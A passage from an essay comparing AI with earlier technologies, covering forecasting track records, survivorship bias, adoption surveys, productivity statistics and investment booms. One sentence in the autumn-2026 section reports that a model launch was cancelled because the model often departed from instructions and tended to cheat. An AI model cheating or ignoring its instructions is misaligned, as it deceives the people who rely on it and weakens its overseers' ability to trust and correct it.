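All of these studies mainly cover technologies that succeeded, a problem statisticians call survivorship bias. Fink and colleagues chose technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted, and Epoch AI's trend includes only those that eventually reached 70% of households. Comin and Mestieri assume that their 25 technologies are representative of everything invented in the period, which is unlikely because most of the 25 were also successes.

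Someone listing transformative technologies in 1955 might have included airships, flying cars and nuclear power. Airships carried paying passengers across the Atlantic, but the business collapsed after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937. Inventors have built flying cars since at least the 1920s without finding a mass market. Nuclear power stations work, but they never produced the almost free electricity that some supporters promised in the 1950s.

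Leaving out failures can greatly inflate a forecast. Suppose ten inventions looked equally promising, and three of them eventually raised national output by 10% while the other seven had no effect. The average effect of the three successes is 10%, but the average for all ten is 3%. A forecaster in the early years could not have known which three would succeed. AI already has too many users to fail in the way flying cars did. Nuclear power is a more relevant warning, because it spread to many countries and still fell far short of what people expected.

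The successes also had common causes. Radio and television needed household electricity, and cars, tractors and early aircraft all used petrol engines. American companies sold most of these products to the same large and increasingly rich population, during the same wars and Depression. Gordon's cluster of inventions may have had a common origin in the science and industry of the late nineteenth century. If so, the success of one of them is weak evidence that a later invention would succeed in different conditions.

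Statisticians have a formula for how much information related cases contain. If *n* cases have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they tell us as much about the average outcome as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent cases. With seven technologies and a correlation of 0.5, the answer is 1.75. Nobody has measured the correlation for these inventions, so 0.5 is only an illustration. But at that level, even a hundred inventions from the same country and period would be worth fewer than two independent ones.

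## What forecasters got right and wrong

With so few independent cases to learn from, a forecaster can also check how earlier predictions turned out. Simon Newcomb's doubts about flight and NASA's plans for Mars are well-known failures, but such examples are poor evidence of how often forecasters are wrong, because people mostly repeat the predictions that look silliest. Some were never made. Caslon Analytics' *Digital Environment guide*, which lists dozens, notes that it is a myth that an American patent official said in 1899 that everything had already been invented. Better evidence comes from researchers who scored whole collections of forecasts, and from forecasters who explained their reasoning in enough detail for others to check it.

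### Henry Adams's law of acceleration

The American historian Henry Adams tried to derive a law of history from a trend. In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter dated 1904, he estimated that the useful power the world got from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. That is a 64-fold increase. Engines became three or four times as efficient, and the rest came from burning more coal. As a check, he took the 30,000 horsepower of an ocean liner in 1905 and halved it for every ten years back to 1835. This gave 234 horsepower, which he considered accurate enough. He wrote that at the same rate of progress, every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power.

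Another century of doubling every ten years would have multiplied the power from coal by 1,024, but world coal output grew only roughly sixfold between 1900 and 2000, and total energy use roughly tenfold. Engines also became more efficient, but not by nearly enough to close the gap. Adams expected bombs to double in force every ten years too, which would have made them 16 times as powerful by 1945, but the Hiroshima bomb was more than a thousand times as powerful as the largest conventional bomb of the war.

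In 1909 Adams went further in his essay *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*. Hatch explains in *History, Science, and Metaphor* that Adams borrowed from physics the idea that a substance changes abruptly from one phase to another, as ice does when it melts, and divided history into similar phases. Adams assumed that the length of each phase in years would be the square root of the length of the previous one. The mechanical phase had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, so the electrical phase would last about 17.5 years and the "ethereal" phase after it about four. Human thought would then reach its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the later phases would take 20 years and about 4.5 years, and the limit would come in about 2025.

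The rule behind the second date is meaningless because its answer depends on the unit of time, even though the date looks impressive now that AI is advancing so quickly. The mechanical phase lasted 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so the electrical phase would have lasted 60 months, or five years, instead of 17.5 years.

Adams had better evidence when he criticised forecasters who expected growth to stop. John Stuart Mill and many others of his time thought the economy would soon settle into a stationary state, and half a century of growth had proved them wrong. The coal figures were good evidence that growth could continue for decades, but they could not show how long.

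### Ogburn's chains of effects

William Ogburn worked more systematically. According to the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*, he listed an invention's uses, then the changes that followed from those uses, then the changes that followed from those. He expected the invention's influence to weaken at each step, though he enjoyed speculating about how the tin can might have contributed to falling birth rates. His team used this method to list 150 effects of radio, published in 1933 as part of a large study of American social trends. Many of these effects, such as smaller differences between regional cultures, had no size or date attached, so nobody can calculate a meaningful hit rate.

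Ogburn's 1946 book on the social effects of aviation covered 21 areas of life. The sociologist Daniel Bell, in a passage reproduced by Caslon Analytics, picks out its forecast that aviation would slightly reduce the number of births. Ogburn reasoned that some families had put off having a child to afford a car, and that others would do the same for an aircraft. The car was a poor precedent because few families ever bought an aircraft. Annual births in the United States instead rose from about 3.4 million in 1946 to 4.3 million in 1957.

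He did better when he extended a steady trend or considered what a new product would compete with. He expected average family income, adjusted for inflation, to double between 1950 and the end of the century, and it slightly more than doubled. In a 1947 article excerpted in Litwin Books' *An illustration of the difficulty of being a good futurist*, he declined to predict how widely people would use newspapers sent by radio to a machine in the home, partly because printed newspapers, delivered by post or messenger, were already cheap.

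For the telephone's centenary in 1976, the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool and his colleagues at MIT collected forecasts of its social effects from the previous hundred years and checked them. One of the best came from Alexander Graham Bell, who in 1878 described to investors in London a network of wires that would connect homes and shops to a central office, and would later connect cities. Forecasts that the telephone would defeat crime came from journalists and reformers, not from the people building the network or experts on policing.

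Many of Bell's contemporaries also expected the telephone to bring entertainment into the home. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* (2026) describes a Hungarian service, started in 1893, that gave more than 6,000 subscribers news, share prices, plays and concerts by telephone. Radio later did this far more cheaply, so the forecasters were right about what people wanted but wrong about which invention would provide it.

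Pool thought people should judge past forecasters gently, because working out what a technology did in the past is almost as hard as predicting what it will do. The telephone, for example, made it easier for companies both to put their offices in skyscrapers and to move them out to the suburbs, so a forecaster who predicted either effect could claim to have been right.

### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

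In 1967 Herman Kahn, a military strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay", the second-best grade. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that about 45% met that standard.

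| Best-rated forecasts | Worst-rated forecasts |
|---|---|
| Cheap, high-capacity communication for homes and businesses | Human hibernation for months or years |
| Pervasive business use of computers | Nuclear explosives for mining, excavation and power |
| Satellite broadcasts direct to homes | Cheap, reasonably effective ground-based missile defence |
| Many uses for lasers | Human hibernation for hours or days |

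The success rate varied greatly by field. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, but no more than half were correct in any of the other eight fields, which included aerospace, health and transport. Albright attributes this to steady trends in the cost and performance of computing, which were already visible in 1967 and had no counterpart for technologies such as hibernation.

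Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates that the innovations would arrive by 2000. A second list in the book makes it unlikely that they meant something weaker, a possibility Muehlhauser considers. That list contained 25 "less likely" innovations, each of which they called an even-money bet, give or take a factor of five. Odds between one to five and five to one are probabilities of about 17% to 83%, so they must have given the innovations on the main list more than an 83% chance.

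Earlier forecasters had a similar success rate. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that fewer than half of the predictions Americans made in those years had come true or were coming true. Specialists in a field did no better than other people. Predictions that things would stay the same did no better than predictions of change, which counts against the view that it is always safer to bet on the status quo.

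Some studies give higher figures. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* rates forecasts made in the 1990s for 2020 at an average accuracy of 0.76 out of 1. It also reports that 89% of them named lines of research that had either succeeded or still looked promising, so the 89% counts technologies that had not arrived after twenty years.

A forecaster's score depends heavily on who does the grading. The software engineer Dan Luu found that only 7% of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions were accurate, while Kurzweil's own count in 2010 was 86%. It is also hard to tell how impressive a score is, because a forecaster can get a high one by predicting only what is almost certain. Muehlhauser (2019) points out in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that old forecasts seldom came with probabilities, and that researchers rarely know how well a simple extrapolation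 or a poll of educated people would have done on the same questions.

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye (2013) found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen and quantitative methods best at predicting when. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-term Forecasts*, Mullins studied forecasts made ten years or more ahead and found that predicted dates were as likely to be too late as too early. This contradicts the common belief that technology forecasters are usually too optimistic. Muehlhauser, whose employer paid for Mullins's study, was not convinced by the "uninformed guess" that both studies used as a baseline for accuracy, but the finding about dates does not depend on it.

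### Do technical forecasts beat social ones?

Many people who study old forecasts conclude that machines are easier to predict than their effects. The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018) quotes the historian Jill Lepore on a set of forecasts from 1968. She found that most of the predicted machines were invented, but that most of these had very different consequences from those the forecasters expected. One contributor, J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs, predicted that sending text and pictures and operating computers remotely would become almost as universal as the telephone, but said he could not guess what this would do to the world.

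Wise found the same difference in forecasts from 1890 to 1940, where predictions of effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of technical change. Part of the gap arises because a predicted effect usually requires both that the machine arrives and that people use it in a particular way. If the machine has a 50% chance of arriving and the effect then has a 50% chance of following, the forecast of the effect has only a 25% chance of coming true, even if the forecaster understands society just as well as technology.

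But accuracy also varied among technical forecasts and among social ones. Hibernation was a technical forecast and failed completely. Some social quantities change slowly enough to predict decades ahead. Muehlhauser lists a 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Ogburn's forecast of family income was also a social one. Forecasters seem to do best with quantities that have a long, steady trend, and worst with chains of consequences in which each step depends on the last.

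Lepore also considered Pool one of the more far-sighted contributors to the 1968 collection, although he wrote about society. Pool expected computers to link people's tax, school, employment and shopping records, and asked whether researchers would have the legal right to combine them. This forecast needed only cheap storage and organisations with an obvious reason to use it.

A more recent example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay that the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo posted in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He correctly expected companies to spend over $100 million on training a single model, the American government to restrict exports of AI chips, and AI systems to give better answers by working through intermediate steps. He did not expect AI to match expert players of the negotiation game Diplomacy until 2025, but a system from Meta was already competitive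 with strong human players in 2022. His largest error was the social prediction that AI-driven propaganda and censorship would divide the internet into separate ideological territories, which has not happened on the scale he described.

The essay fits the usual pattern, except that export controls are a political decision rather than a technical advance. It is also weak evidence about forecasters in general, since people still discuss it mainly because of what it got right.

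### Forecasts of AI since 2024

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of AI progress with what different groups had expected. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting competitions, underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

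| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
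| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a great open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

The mathematics forecast came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. It put the event about 28 years too late, and the event happened less than two years after the survey. Todd had given it only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

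Todd blames two mistakes for his forecasts of AI progress being too slow. He assumed progress would fall partway back to its earlier trend after speeding up in 2024, but it stayed on the faster one. He also misread how test scores rise. When a score grows by a constant factor, going from 2% to 4% takes about as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one quickly.

Even forecasts known for being aggressive were too low on some measures. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But Kokotajlo and his coauthors estimate that overall progress has been 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

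The misses in the table are not independent, and a single unexpected acceleration could explain most of them. They therefore show that forecasters misjudged one important trend, but not that forecasters will always underestimate progress. If AI progress slowed next year, forecasters who had corrected for this mistake would probably overestimate progress.

An older forecast failed in a similar way despite a careful quantitative model. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI system as capable as a person, and when companies would have that much. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with foreseeing that more computing power would drive AI progress. But her central date was in the 2050s, about twenty years too late according to the article. Her model is a counterexample to Fye's finding that quantitative methods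 are best at predicting timing.

Forecasts about jobs and the economy have fared differently. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions. By August 2026 it had settled only five and counted one as correct, the prediction of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four failures included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five predictions chosen for their prominence cannot show how accurate AI forecasters are on average, but these two failures were both about work, where bold forecasts have been too early.

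In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, predicted that within five years computers would read scans better than any radiologist, and that the profession would disappear. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) reports the two reasons he now gives for his mistake. First, hospitals did more scans when reading them became cheaper and faster, much as canals increased the amount of work for horses. Second, he had based his idea of the job on a former student who only read scans, while most radiologists have other duties. AI has since taken over more of the reading, so Hinton's forecast about the technology was closer to the truth than his forecast about the profession.

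Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, argues that people in the AI industry have earned trust for their predictions of what AI can do, but not for their predictions that it will transform the world. The record so far supports that distinction, but it doesn't show that the effects will stay small, because we can't yet tell whether the forecasts of disruption were wrong or just too early.

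### The Technological Richter Scale

Nate Silver introduced the Technological Richter Scale in his book *On the Edge* (2024), and Zvi quotes his definitions in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. The scale is logarithmic, like the earthquake scale, so each level is ten times as powerful as the one below. Inventions become rarer as the level rises. Level 1 is like a half-formed thought in the shower, and Post-it notes only just reach level 6.

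The expert forecasts for 2040 mentioned earlier come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which also surveys superforecasters. The two groups gave similar average answers in April and May 2026:

| Level | Silver's description | His examples | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | A leading invention of the decade | Credit cards, social media | 30% (levels 1 to 7) | 34.5% (levels 1 to 7) |
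| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century | Cars, electricity, the internet | 35% | 34% |
| 9 | Among the most important inventions of all time | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons | 24% | 23% |
| 10 | The start of a new epoch | AI taking humanity's dominant position | 11% | 8.5% |

The panel had first answered the question in the summer of 2025. Among people who took part both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The level superforecasters most often chose as the likeliest outcome rose from 7 in 2025 to 8 in 2026. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. These shifts are smaller than the surprises of that year might suggest. Among the experts and superforecasters, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one.

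Silver's rankings are debatable. Zvi objects that Silver places blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, above the microwave oven. In an informal poll, Zvi's readers ranked electricity well above cars and the internet, though Silver puts all three at the same level. Nuclear weapons are at level 9 largely because of what they could do, while most other inventions are ranked by the effects they have already had. Two panel members could therefore agree about AI's effects in 2040 but assign it different levels if only one of them counted risks that had not come true.

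The scale also doesn't specify when to judge an invention. About eighteen years after Edison's first generating stations, hardly any American homes had electric light, so electricity would not have looked like a level 8 technology. The panel's deadline of 2040 is about eighteen years after ChatGPT's release, so a member who expects AI to follow electricity's path exactly could choose a low level for 2040 and still believe AI will reach level 8 later.

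Zvi doubts that AI could stop at level 9, because a system powerful enough to match agriculture or fire would probably soon lead to one that surpassed human abilities altogether. The panel evidently disagrees, since its experts give level 9 more than twice the probability of level 10. The disagreement matters a great deal if each level really is ten times as powerful as the one below. Counting electricity's effect as 1, the top three levels contribute

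0.35 × 1 + 0.24 × 10 + 0.11 × 100 = 13.75

to the expected effect, and level 10 accounts for 11 of that. An average level of 8.06 sounds like a forecast of another electricity, but on Silver's own definition about four-fifths of the expected effect comes from an outcome to which the experts give an 11% chance.

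## How AI compares so far

The experts who give AI about a 70% chance of at least equalling electricity by 2040 have only a few years of widespread use to judge from. Most comparisons date the spread of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or computer code on request, from OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Four years is long enough to count users, working hours and money spent, but most earlier technologies took decades to affect output.

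### How many people use AI

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey Americans aged 18 to 64 every quarter. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026), they report that 44.6% used generative AI for some purpose in the third quarter of 2024 and 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, about ten percentage points a year, the share would pass 70% in 2027, less than five years after ChatGPT's release. Television took about eight years from 1948 to reach 70% of American households.

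In an earlier paper based on their 2024 surveys, Bick, Blandin and Deming compared the adoption of AI with that of the personal computer and the internet, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. They found that people had adopted AI at work about as fast as the personal computer, and had adopted AI overall faster than either technology. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) extends the comparison and puts AI adoption at about 53% after three years. The report calls this population-level adoption, but the figure is an average of the 2025 surveys of working-age Americans.

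Epoch AI compared ChatGPT's adoption with its trend line for how quickly American households adopt new technologies. Extended to 2022, the line implies that a new technology would take about eight years to reach 10% of households and ten and a half to reach 30%. Epoch AI estimates that 10% of Americans were using ChatGPT every week within two years of its release, and 30% about six months later.

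ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide in December 2026, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Google's Gemini app had reached one billion users by October, according to the Associated Press's *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026). Many people use both, so the totals can't be added.

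ChatGPT's user growth has slowed. Company figures collected in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) put weekly users at 250 million in October 2024, 800 million a year later and 1.2 billion in autumn 2026. The total more than tripled in the first year and grew by half in the second. The number of users added also fell, from 550 million to 400 million, which would fit an S-curve past its turning point. However, some new chatbot users may have chosen a rival.

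Total AI use is growing faster than the number of ChatGPT users. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that the amount of text other companies' software exchanged with Google's models grew by 40% in three months. At that rate, it would grow nearly fourfold in a year. Some of this growth may come from models writing longer answers rather than doing more useful work.

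### Why the adoption curves are hard to compare

Starting to use AI takes little commitment. Anyone with a phone can open a ChatGPT account for free, whereas a Model T cost more than two months' wages even after years of price cuts. About 100 million people and business users pay for ChatGPT, roughly 8% of its weekly users.

AI also spread over networks and devices that others had spent decades building. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) attributes the speed of its adoption partly to this infrastructure and to people being able to use AI by typing or speaking, without training. Radio and television had a similar advantage in homes that already had electricity. AI's advantage makes the comparison with earlier technologies less even, but the next AI product can also spread over the same phones and networks.

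The starting dates also affect the comparison. Stanford HAI counts the personal computer from 1981, the internet from 1995 and generative AI from 2022. Counting the personal computer from 1977, when several companies began selling ready-made home computers, would make its adoption look slower. Counting AI from GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, would add two years to its adoption time. Epoch AI considers a 2020 start defensible but finds that AI would still be ahead of the historical trend.

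Differences in survey questions can affect estimates of AI use more than a few years of growth do. Stanford HAI also publishes Microsoft's estimate that only 28.3% of Americans used AI in late 2025, about half the level in the survey by Bick and colleagues. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) shows a similar gap in its own polling. More than half of respondents had used at least one AI tool in the past week, but only 38.9% said they used AI at least once or twice a week.

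Business surveys differ even more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) finds that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while about 41% of workers used generative AI at work. A third survey, of senior leaders, implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI, according to TechInformed. These figures can all be roughly right. If one company with 1,000 employees adopts AI and nine companies with ten employees each do not, 10% of firms have adopted it, but 92% of workers are at a firm that has.

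Popular charts showing how long each technology took to reach 50 million users are even less reliable. They often give radio 38 years, which only makes sense if the count starts with the wireless telegraph of the 1890s. About 40% of American homes had a radio by April 1930, less than ten years after regular broadcasting began. The country had about 123 million people, so roughly 49 million lived in a home with one. A fixed target also becomes easier to reach as markets grow. Fifty million people were about 40% of Americans in 1930, but less than 1% of the world's internet users today.

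Newer charts of how long services took to reach a billion users have similar problems. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* gives Facebook eight and a half years, while BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) gives it six. The first figure is correct if the count runs from Facebook's launch in February 2004 to October 2012, when it announced a billion monthly users. Six years fits only if the count starts in September 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public. OpenAI also reports weekly users while its rivals report monthly ones, as TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* points out. A monthly count includes people who used a service only once in the month.

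### From users to working hours

AI looks much less widespread when measured by working time. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives three results from the survey by Bick and colleagues for the second quarter of 2026:

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Workers who used generative AI for their job in the past week | 39.2% |
| Work hours in which people used it | 6.3% |
| Work hours it saved, by workers' own estimates | 2.2% |

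For a 40-hour week, these figures imply about two and a half hours of AI-assisted work per worker and just over 50 minutes saved. Among people who used AI that week, the averages are about six and a half hours of assisted work and just over two hours saved.

AI use is broad but shallow. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) finds that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use it. But only 40% of occupations, and less than 3% of job tasks, are ones where at least half of workers use it. Use also varies widely between companies. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that its models produce 8.3 times as much text per active user at the top tenth of firms as at typical ones.

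Outside work, people spend far less time with AI than earlier generations spent with television. Epoch AI reports that ChatGPT users averaged 17 minutes a day in the app in November 2025, whereas the average household with a television in 1950 watched it for four and a half hours. But time with a chatbot is becoming a worse measure of use, because OpenAI's new agents, which it calls dots, can browse websites and monitor a user's email while the user does something else.

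Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving American factory machinery in 1899, and productivity did not surge until they supplied more than half. AI might similarly have to assist half of all work hours before productivity surges, though nobody knows whether 50% is the right threshold. The share of work hours assisted by AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in a little over a year and a half. It would reach 50% in 30 to 35 years if it kept gaining the same number of percentage points each year, but in only seven or eight if it kept growing by the same proportion. It is not yet possible to tell from the data which path AI use is following.

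### Productivity after four years

Official statistics show healthy American productivity growth but no clear jump due to AI. Output per hour outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures of 5 November reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Output per hour has grown 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019.

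AI cannot explain all of that improvement, since three of those years came before ChatGPT. Productivity growth also has not sped up as more people have used AI. It fell from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025, according to the revised figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*. The 2025 rate is below the 2.8% a year that American businesses achieved during the computer boom of 1995 to 2004.

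Quarterly figures are especially uncertain. A preliminary estimate puts productivity growth at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026. In September the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put second-quarter growth at 1.4%, and two months later the agency raised that estimate to 2.1%. The computer boom of the 1990s also became clear only after revisions.

The time that workers say they save gives a rough idea of how much AI might be contributing to productivity growth. The quarterly series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) rises from 1.41% of work hours in the last quarter of 2024 to 2.17% in the second quarter of 2026, or about 0.5 percentage points a year. If workers had used all of this time to produce more, AI would account for roughly a quarter of recent productivity growth and would be contributing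 about a third as much each year as information technology did during the computer boom.

The true contribution could be smaller, because workers may overestimate their savings or use the time to rest. It could also be larger, because the question doesn't measure improvements in the quality of work or tasks that AI does without a worker. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan uses an earlier estimate that AI assisted 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. Assuming a gain equal to a quarter of those hours, he suggests that AI would raise productivity by 0.125 to 0.875%. The same calculation with the latest figure of 6.3% gives about 1.6%, nearly twice the top of his range. This is the total gain since AI arrived, not a yearly one.

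AI has produced large gains on particular tasks in controlled studies. In the studies that Stanford HAI lists, marketing output rose by half, software developers produced 26% more and customer support improved by 14 to 15%. The national effect could still be small, because workers use AI for only a small share of their working time and it helps less with tasks that need deeper reasoning.

Most companies have not yet seen AI improve their profits. Stanford HAI cites a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey in which 88% of organisations used AI in at least one part of their business. Of these organisations, 36% said AI had improved profitability and 36% said it had made no difference, while most of the rest did not know. These answers are managers' impressions, and may be too favourable if managers want to believe that an AI system they recently paid for works.

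Economists disagree about whether national figures already show an effect of AI. Bick and colleagues argued in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* that the time savings were beginning to appear in productivity data. However, Hiring Lab (2026) lists early effects of AI as only one possible cause of the recent productivity trend, along with other efficiency gains and a better match between workers and jobs. If AI follows the productivity J-curve, official figures would understate its contribution at this stage.

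The lack of a clear effect after four years is weak evidence about AI's eventual size, because earlier technologies had not visibly changed national output by then either:

| Technology | Start of the count | About four years later |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882, Edison's New York power station | A few factories ran motors; hardly any homes had electric light |
| Cinema | 1905, first nickelodeons | Cinemas had about half of Boston's theatre seats |
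| Cars | 1908, Model T | About one motor vehicle for every 100 Americans |
| Radio | 1920, regular broadcasting | Fewer than 10% of households had one |
| Television | 1948, early postwar sales | 34% of households had one |
| Aviation | 1914, first scheduled passenger service | The service had closed, and aircraft were mainly military |
| Spaceflight | 1957, Sputnik | Two people had orbited the Earth; no commercial satellites |
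| Generative AI | 2022, ChatGPT | 62% of working-age Americans used it; it assisted 6% of work hours |

AI has more users than any of the earlier technologies had at the same age, though many use it only lightly. Fast adoption need not bring faster growth, as cinema's history shows.

Some effects of AI would not appear in output even if they were large. Stanford HAI reports a study of how much money Americans would want in exchange for giving up generative AI for a month. The mean was $125 per user in early 2026, which comes to $172 billion a year for about 115 million users, or roughly half a per cent of GDP. But the median was $11.40, so a minority of users account for most of the value.

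Job losses can also be concentrated in one group, as they were among cinema musicians. Stanford HAI reports that employment among American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024, although overall employment shows no large losses. AI did not necessarily cause the fall, since technology companies may have cut hiring for other reasons.

### Spending compared with earlier investment booms

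Companies have invested in AI much faster than workers have changed how they spend their time. Infobae's *Gemini superó los 1.000 millones de usuarios* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to invest $195–205 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres and chips, and more than $300 billion in 2027. The 2026 figure equals about 0.6% of American GDP.

VoxBooster, which compiles figures from press reports, puts capital spending by the largest cloud companies at $725 billion in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, with about three-quarters of it going to AI. That would be around $540 billion for AI, or 1.7% of American GDP. The comparisons with earlier booms are approximate:

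| Investment boom | Yearly spending as a share of national output |
|---|---|
| British railways, 1847 | About 7% |
| American electric utilities, mid-1920s | About 1% |
| American telecoms companies, 2000 | About 1.2% |
| Largest cloud companies' spending on AI, 2026 | About 1.7% |

On these figures, AI spending is larger than telecoms spending was at its peak but much smaller than spending during Britain's railway boom. The AI share somewhat overstates investment in the United States, because the companies also build data centres abroad. The electricity share is too low because it leaves out the motors, wiring and new buildings that factories paid for themselves.

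Stanford HAI's total of $582 billion in corporate AI investment in 2025 includes about $214 billion of mergers and acquisitions, in which investors bought existing companies and did not necessarily build anything new.

AI equipment also wears out or becomes obsolete sooner than railways did. Replacing $100 billion of chips that last five years costs an average of $20 billion a year, compared with $2 billion a year for $100 billion of tracks and tunnels that last fifty. AI companies therefore need customers sooner than railway companies did.

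By Mediasat's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic together now earn about $27 billion a quarter, or a little over $100 billion a year. Cloud companies sell AI services too, and Google's cloud revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter. Alphabet still invested about $9 billion more that quarter than its business generated in cash.

Heavy investment in AI shows what companies expect from it, but those expectations may be wrong. British railways and American telecoms networks proved useful for decades, but many of the people who financed them lost money. Building data centres also adds to GDP straight away, even if they are never used productively, so forecasters should distinguish between growth from building AI and growth from using it.

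### How fast AI improved in autumn 2026

AI itself is changing faster than any of these economic measures. On 28 October Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, two weeks after its previous model, Argon. Infobae reports that Carbon ranked first in the testing company Artificial Analysis's index of AI capability, and that Google's chief executive said it beat Argon in almost every area. But Carbon made up facts more often than Argon, and Google at first offered it only to selected cybersecurity specialists.

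Companies are not always willing to release a more capable model. In September OpenAI called off the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual conference because the model too often departed from instructions and tended to cheat, according to TVN24. It instead released GPT-6.1 Sol, which was almost as capable, cost a fifth as much and followed instructions better.

Tests on real jobs also show a gap between capability and usefulness. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* describes a study, published on 17 November, in which six models attempted tasks from the organisation's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its index of AI capability. A report in October had found that leading models handled well-defined tasks reliably but failed on more open-ended parts of the work.

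Improvements in AI reach existing users much faster than improvements in earlier machines did. A factory owner in 1900 might have kept a working steam engine for decades, and a driver who bought a car in 1912 still had the same car the next year. Epoch AI found that customers who pay to connect their own software to Anthropic's models moved almost all of their use to each new model within two months. AI could therefore become more useful to existing users even if their number stopped growing, though companies would still have to reorganise their work to benefit fully.

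## Whether AI belongs with these technologies

People who accept the comparison with earlier technologies expect companies to take decades to reorganise their work around AI, while those who reject it expect this to happen sooner because AI could do much of the reorganising.

### The normal-technology thesis

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case for the comparison in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so by "normal" they don't mean that AI's effects will be small. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, and they think people can keep control of it as they have of other powerful tools. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a 2026 lecture to AI researchers, Narayanan put AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

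The thesis divides the path from research to economic effects into four stages, each with its own speed limits:

| Stage | Example from software | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models that can write code | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | Coding agents, which write and test programs | Making a product reliable, especially where errors are costly |
| Early use | Programmers find out which tasks to hand over | People take time to learn and to change habits |
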